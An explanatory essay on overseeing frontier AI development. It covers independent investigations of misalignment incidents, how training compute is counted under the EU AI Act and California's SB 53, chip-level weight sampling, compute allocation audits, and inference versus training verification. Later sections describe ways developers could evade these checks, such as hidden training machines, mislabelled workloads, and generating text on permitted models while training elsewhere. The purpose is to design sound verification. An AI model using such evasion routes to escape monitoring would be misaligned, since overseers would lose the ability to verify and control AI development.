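On 28 July 2026, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. Under the proposal, as described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, independent researchers would lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. They would run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They would also use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar episodes. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

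Searching the training data takes far less computation than an ablation test, but it is difficult when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 1,000 of the example model's 81.9 million trajectories contain the behaviour. A classifier that finds all of them and wrongly flags just 0.1% of the rest would produce about 82,000 false alarms, so only 1.2% of the trajectories it flagged would contain the behaviour. Investigators would need a stricter second check of the flagged trajectories and would have to read a sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many cases the classifier missed.

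The proposal would cover parts of a model's history that ordinary outside testing doesn't. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, a company that tests models for dangerous behaviour, has an interest in the outcome because it is preparing to do such work itself. Its argument still fits the facts, because the research model was never meant for release and so would never have had a final pre-release test.

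Developers have accepted some of this. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun to put Amodei's September proposal into practice by giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Instead, it gives evaluators the evidence and lets them publish their conclusions. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the team has six members, that Anthropic can't veto publication, and that METR may say publicly whether it considers any redactions justified.

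METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early result under close access, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not an incident. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. When the chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked why, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that the information could speed up other AI developers and that the committee couldn't have it either. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

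Commercial secrecy is a reasonable concern, but it hides some of the facts most needed to find a behaviour's cause. In the review of OpenAI's grading error, the most important missing fact was the scale of the reinforcement learning. A developer could show that figure to an outside investigator, who would publish only what follows from it, such as the smallest effect the company's tests could have detected. Readers would still have to trust the investigator's arithmetic, but they could judge whether the tests were sensitive enough for a finding of "no effect" to be informative.

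## Counting training compute when runs stop, restart and change size

OpenAI wouldn't tell Redwood Research how much reinforcement learning its models had undergone, but some laws require developers to work out such figures. These laws impose duties once a model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, passes a threshold. In theory, a developer can calculate this number from the size of the model and the amount of text. But when a run keeps losing machines, the developer also repeats some work and discards some, and so has to decide which operations count.

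### Operations that shape the weights and operations that chips perform

For a model with N parameters and D tokens, the usual estimates are

training ≈ 6 × N × D

generation ≈ 2 × N × D

When a model processes a token, each weight takes part in two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which takes about four more operations per weight because it computes two sets of gradients, one for the weights and one for the values that pass between layers. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, in which case N is the number in use. The example model uses all 100 billion.

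| Work | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 100 billion × 16 trillion | 9.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning updates | 6 × 100 billion × 655.4 billion | 3.93 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × 100 billion × 2 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| **All training steps** | | **9.994 × 10²⁴** |
| Generating the trajectories | 2 × 100 billion × 655.4 billion | 1.31 × 10²³ |
| **Training steps and generation** | | **1.013 × 10²⁵** |

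The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The training steps alone total 0.06% less than that, and counting generation as well puts the model above the threshold. Redoing 2% of the reinforcement learning updates after interruptions would add 7.9 × 10²¹ operations, which is also enough to exceed it. Pretraining is so much larger that repeating 0.06% of it would have the same effect.

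Only one version of a repeated step leads to the released weights. A compute count can therefore include only the operations that shaped the final weights, or everything the chips did. The choice also affects whether other kinds of work are counted, as the table shows for some that the example run might involve.

| Extra work | Extra operations | Effect on the released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating 2% of the reinforcement learning updates | 7.9 × 10²¹ | None from the abandoned versions |
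| Grading every trajectory with a 10-billion-parameter model | 1.3 × 10²² | Through the rewards |
| Generating trajectories that the system then rejects, if it rejects a quarter of them | 4.4 × 10²² | Only through the choice of what to keep |
| Recomputing intermediate values to save memory | Up to 3.3 × 10²⁴ | None beyond that of the original calculation |

The last row is by far the largest. Many trainers discard the intermediate values from the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. If they recompute all of them, training takes eight operations per parameter per token instead of six.

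The formulas are also approximate because they leave out the part of attention that compares each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. For a typical design with 80 layers and about 100 billion weights, this part adds roughly 6.5% when training on trajectories of 8,000 tokens. In the example, that is 2.6 × 10²² operations, over four times the gap between the training total and the threshold.

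A developer can instead estimate compute from the hardware:

operations ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

where utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the job achieves. A B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 6,000 of them would finish the example's pretraining in about 21 days. If the true utilisation were 42%, the estimate would be 5% too low, an error more than 80 times the example's gap.

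Interruptions make utilisation easy to get wrong. Salpekar and colleagues calculated that a job on 100,000 GPUs would spend only 44% of its time training if every failure forced a full restart. Someone who measured utilisation only while such a job was training and applied that figure to the whole rental period would overestimate the compute by a factor of 2.3.

### What European law counts

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will, and must assess and reduce serious risks from the model. Under Recital 111 of the Act, cumulative compute covers work "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation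 and fine-tuning. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 build on this definition. The rollouts in the example are synthetic data, so the developer should count the compute used to generate them, which puts the model over the threshold.

The same wording doesn't clearly exclude work whose results were discarded. The developer generated the rejected trajectories to improve the model, so they fit it well. An abandoned branch fits too, since the developer meant those steps to train the model. The argument for leaving the branch out is that repeating a step doesn't make the model more capable, so counting it twice mostly measures how unreliable the machines were. A developer near the threshold could avoid relying on either reading by calculating both totals, which takes little effort if its log includes abandoned branches.

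The guidelines let providers choose their method of estimation, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30%. In the example, 30% is about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly 380 times the compute needed to redo 2% of the reinforcement learning updates. If training stopped five times a day and repeated 15 minutes of work each time, the repeats would take up about 5% of the chips' time and add about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, less than a fifth of the permitted error. Of the items in the table above, only full recomputation of intermediate values exceeds the margin, because it adds a third.

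Given the permitted error, interruptions don't matter for the accuracy of a reported figure, but the threshold stays the same. If the developer reports 9.994 × 10²⁴ with an error of up to 30%, the true figure could be from about 7.0 × 10²⁴ to 13.0 × 10²⁴. That estimate is accurate enough to report, but too imprecise to show whether the model is above or below the threshold. Under the guidelines, providers should also estimate their compute before a large pretraining run begins, when nobody knows how many interruptions it will have.

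Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For the example's base model, a third is 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Another company could repeat all of the example's post-training, including the rollouts, with about 5.3 × 10²³ operations, a sixth of that threshold. It could therefore turn a plain text predictor into a capable agent without counting as the provider of a new model under the one-third test.

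If the modifier doesn't know the original's compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant threshold. That is 3.3 × 10²⁴ if the original poses systemic risk. Otherwise it is 3.3 × 10²², a third of the 10²³ above which the guidelines generally treat a generative model as general-purpose. The same post-training would be 16 times this lower limit. Whether the second company has a provider's duties could therefore depend on whether the first disclosed its compute.

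### The American thresholds and Anthropic's figure

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", who, according to the National Law Review, are anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. A developer can therefore come under the law before a run finishes. The New York and Illinois laws use the same threshold. The example model's training compute is about a tenth of that threshold, however one counts it.

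SB 53 adds up the compute used in the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by dividing training into stages. "Reinforcement learning" arguably includes generating the rollouts, but the law doesn't settle this, nor does it set a permitted error for the total. The law also covers integer operations, so training with 8-bit integers, which the makers of Open-1B used for most of their calculations, wouldn't keep a developer below the threshold.

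When California reviews these definitions each year, its Department of Technology must consider how simple they are to apply, whether a developer can know its status before training, and whether outsiders can verify it. A count based on planned parameters and tokens fits these aims better than one that includes every repeated step, since nobody can know the repeats in advance. Either count is hard for outsiders to verify, because developers often keep both numbers secret.

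On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. This shows how far below the American threshold an advanced model can be. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Whether it is included probably matters less here than it would for a model near the threshold, although generation adds a third to the compute for reinforcement learning updates in the example.

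Anthropic could still fall under SB 53 despite Kaplan's statement. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, and "most" leaves room for larger ones. But the law requires transparency reports only for frontier models. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations isn't one, even if it outperforms every model that is. The European threshold is ten times lower and could still cover that model.

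Outsiders had generally put the numbers higher. The commenter Vladimir Nesov had guessed that training one series of Claude models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations in an 8-bit format, or the work of about 50,000 H100 GPUs. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov revised this, saying that 25,000 GPUs working in a 16-bit format may be closer. Such estimates are difficult partly because an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so even someone who knew how many chips a company had used could misjudge the compute by a factor of two.

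Kaplan attributes the low figures to rapid progress in algorithms. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports his view that training compute is no longer a good enough indicator of what a model can do. backslashN worries about what this means for international agreements, since some proposals assume that any cluster able to train a dangerous model would be large enough to monitor. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If the strongest models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a rival would still need 10²⁶ operations to match them.

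One alternative is to limit the loss a model reaches in pretraining. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on this measure. Interruptions don't complicate the measurement, because the evaluator tests the finished weights and doesn't need to know how many steps the job repeated. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital, Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone could encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, the stage with the least reproducible data.

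A threshold for individual runs also leaves out most of what a large company does with its chips. A run at the threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, assuming $2 per hour for an H100 and 40% utilisation. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis from the research group Epoch AI, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The run would account for about 1.4% of that.

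### Sampling the weights on chips

So far, the counts all come from the developer. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, one of the researchers behind proof-of-training-data, set out a way for inspectors to check them. Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind. The scheme is meant for an agreement, perhaps between rival countries, that restricts large training runs:

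1. Software built into each chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the weights in its memory and stores a hash that an inspector can read later.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each run, with enough data, settings and checkpoints to show how the weights came about.
3. Inspectors read the hashes from a random sample of chips. The developer must match each one to a transcript, and the inspectors check the transcript by replaying parts of it.
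4. Governments track the chips themselves, so that nobody can build up a large stock that inspectors don't know about.

The inspectors need only a few snapshots to catch a large run. If chips take snapshots at random times, the chance that the sample includes at least one from a given run is about

1 − e^(−rHs)

where r is the number of snapshots per chip-hour, H the run's chip-hours and s the share of snapshots that inspectors read. The example's pretraining takes about 3 million chip-hours on B200s. One snapshot per chip every 1,000 hours would produce about 3,000 snapshots, and reading one in 1,000 of them would give a 95% chance of finding the run.

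The formula depends on the number of chip-hours, not on which chips did the work, so machines can join or leave the run without weakening the sample as long as all of them are monitored. Elastic training makes it harder to monitor them all because a job can use spot machines from several owners. If 40% of the chip-hours were on unmonitored machines, the chance of finding the run would fall to about 83%. A cloud company would also have to keep a chip's snapshots after the job that made them was gone.

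Matching a snapshot to a transcript is a larger problem. Resharding changes which slice of the weights each chip holds, so the inspector has to know how the job divided the model when the snapshot was taken. If the snapshot falls between two checkpoints, the developer also has to recreate the weights bit for bit, using deterministic software and the original arrangement of workers. A fingerprint that tolerated small differences would be easier to match, but forgers could exploit that tolerance, as they did in proof-of-learning.

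Abandoned branches can look like secret training. Suppose a chip in the example run took a snapshot during the first version of fine-tuning step 520, shortly before the machines became unavailable. The snapshot's hash would match nothing in the released model's history. To explain the snapshot, an honest developer would need to have kept the abandoned branch's log and would have to rerun the step on 64 workers.

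In reinforcement learning, most snapshots would come from generators, and the developer may not have kept the policy versions they used. The developer would then have to rebuild an old version from the last full checkpoint and the saved trajectories before it could match the hash. Shavit's scheme can still work for such a run, but it needs a transcript close to the minimal record described earlier, including the trainer's layout at every step.

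### Disclosing how a company uses all its compute

Two proposals from November 2026 would verify a company's total use of compute instead of counting operations in one run. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) was written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants frontier companies to slow down, or "pace", development. It proposes that companies regularly report what share of their compute goes to AI research, safety research, customers and other uses, and that outside auditors check the reports. The auditors would have to establish that the compute they can see is used as claimed and that there is no hidden compute.

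Lifland argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI development, short of switching off the chips, needs this kind of verification. For example, a rule that requires approval before large training runs fails if a company can train on machines the auditors don't know about. Lifland also argues that delaying training runs is not enough, because researchers would keep improving their algorithms. The unused improvements could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities once training resumed, or a rival could steal them. Kaplan's figures support this concern, since they suggest that better methods have replaced a good deal of computation.

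*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes the records such a system would need. A company would log every workload in a database, with its GPU-hours, chip type, time and user. For research jobs, it would also record the code, the datasets, and any jobs and AI agents they started. For inference, it would record the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. It would also keep a transcript unless it had promised the customer not to retain the data.

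The company would then convert the GPU-hours of different chips into a common unit and use both AI and people to classify the workloads. It might publish the totals every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from those it had classified as not improving capabilities. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, 64% of the compute is used for research that makes AI more capable, 19% is used to serve customers, and 7% is idle. A further 2% serves customers but also produces text that the company trains on.

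Under their definitions, an elastic run would appear in several categories.

| Part of the run | Category |
|---|---|
| Steps that led to the release | Research on capabilities |
| Steps on an abandoned branch | Research on capabilities |
| Rollouts | Internal inference that serves capabilities |
| Spare machines and downtime | Idle |
| Customer conversations used for training | Serving customers, but marked as trained on |

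Counting GPU-hours avoids the dispute about repeated steps, because the chips ran those steps whether or not they shaped the final weights. Downtime is harder to count, because a job occupies its machines even when it isn't training. In the case where failures leave 44% of the time for training, logging the rest as idle would leave out more than half of the GPU-hours the job occupied. A company could also label a job idle when it wasn't, so auditors would want to compare reported downtime with the restart log or the machines' power use.

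The choice of unit also changes how large reinforcement learning appears. By the formulas above, generation accounts for a quarter of the example's reinforcement learning operations, and updates for the rest. In Beam's run, however, generators had 82% of the GPUs. Generating text one token at a time uses a chip's arithmetic units poorly, and generators often wait for tools as well. If Reflection trained once on every token that Beam generated, each training GPU would have performed about 13 times as many of these operations as each generator. Generation would therefore make up most of a total reported in GPU-hours, while training would make up most of the operations counted toward a compute threshold.

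Dean and Larsen consider seven ways of cheating. In five, a company might log a workload wrongly or leave it out somewhere between the chips and the database. In the other two, which come after that stage, a company could use compute that belongs to someone else or classify capabilities research as something harmless. Dean and Larsen think only these two could happen without deliberate deception, since staff under pressure to meet a target might gradually stretch the definitions. They therefore want each report to state explicitly that the company isn't doing either.

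They don't think the basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong incentives to cheat. They argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6% despite those incentives. That would be precise enough to verify the change they have in mind, a fall in capabilities research from 66% of compute to 20%, but much too coarse to rule out a single large run. If the error is 6% of all a company's compute, then at Anthropic's rate of spending it amounts to about $600 million a quarter, enough for four runs of 10²⁶ operations at the price assumed earlier.

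The 6% figure comes from an argument about possible attacks, and no company has yet tested the full system. Some companies have begun to publish the underlying numbers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation as one of its three measures, and the company plans to let its embedded evaluators monitor them. Dean and Larsen suggest putting such disclosures in a company's SB 53 framework at first, and later in financial reports or another channel where false statements carry real liability.

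### Verifying inference or verifying training

An international agreement would need stronger checks than a company's own database. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a non-specialist, concludes that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification tools would let the data centres restart for permitted work.

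Researchers disagree about which work to make verifiable first. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) distinguishes two approaches. Inference-only verification would establish that monitored chips do nothing except run permitted models, for example by recomputing a sample of the models' answers. It could support a complete pause on training. Training verification would check that training follows agreed limits, such as a maximum number of operations. It is technically harder but would let some training continue.

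Inference is a practical place to start because the weights of a permitted model don't change, so a verifier can keep a copy and check each answer separately. Checking a training step takes far more information, as the replay methods showed. The AI 2040 plan therefore proposes to verify inference first and training later. Lui warns against putting all or most of the technical and political effort into inference, but doesn't oppose that work or want to go straight to training.

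Rollouts are a reason to take the warning seriously, because generating a rollout is inference, just like answering a customer. A verifier who recomputed a rollout would find that the declared model had generated it, but could not tell what happened to the text afterwards.

Checking the weights would still expose ordinary reinforcement learning. The example's generators load a new policy version after each of 10,000 updates, and none of those versions would be on a list of permitted models. To evade the check, a developer would have to generate all the text with one permitted model and train on it somewhere else. Reinforcement learning on very stale text worked less well in Fu and colleagues' tests. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this limitation. The developer could generate many answers with a permitted model, keep the best, and train another model on them.

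The hidden part of such a project could be small. If the project divided its GPUs as Beam did, the monitored data centre could do most of the computation, leaving only the updates to the secret one. Restricting the connection between them wouldn't help much, because the example's 2.6 TB of trajectories would fit on a single hard drive.

Inference-only verification therefore also needs a way to find undeclared training machines, the second of the two things Lifland wants auditors to establish. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms for governing models when they run instead of when they are trained. Fifteen already have some commercial technology behind them, but Ansari rated none adequate against a highly capable state that operates the models itself.

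Training verification could cover both the update and the text, but the verifier would have to handle changing machines, mixed policy versions and abandoned branches, and no published replay test has covered elastic reinforcement learning. As a workable compromise, a verifier might check a sample of the generators' answers and replay only selected updates from the trainer. Dean and Larsen's field for whether inference feeds into training would connect the two checks if auditors could check it against the trajectories in the trainer's log.
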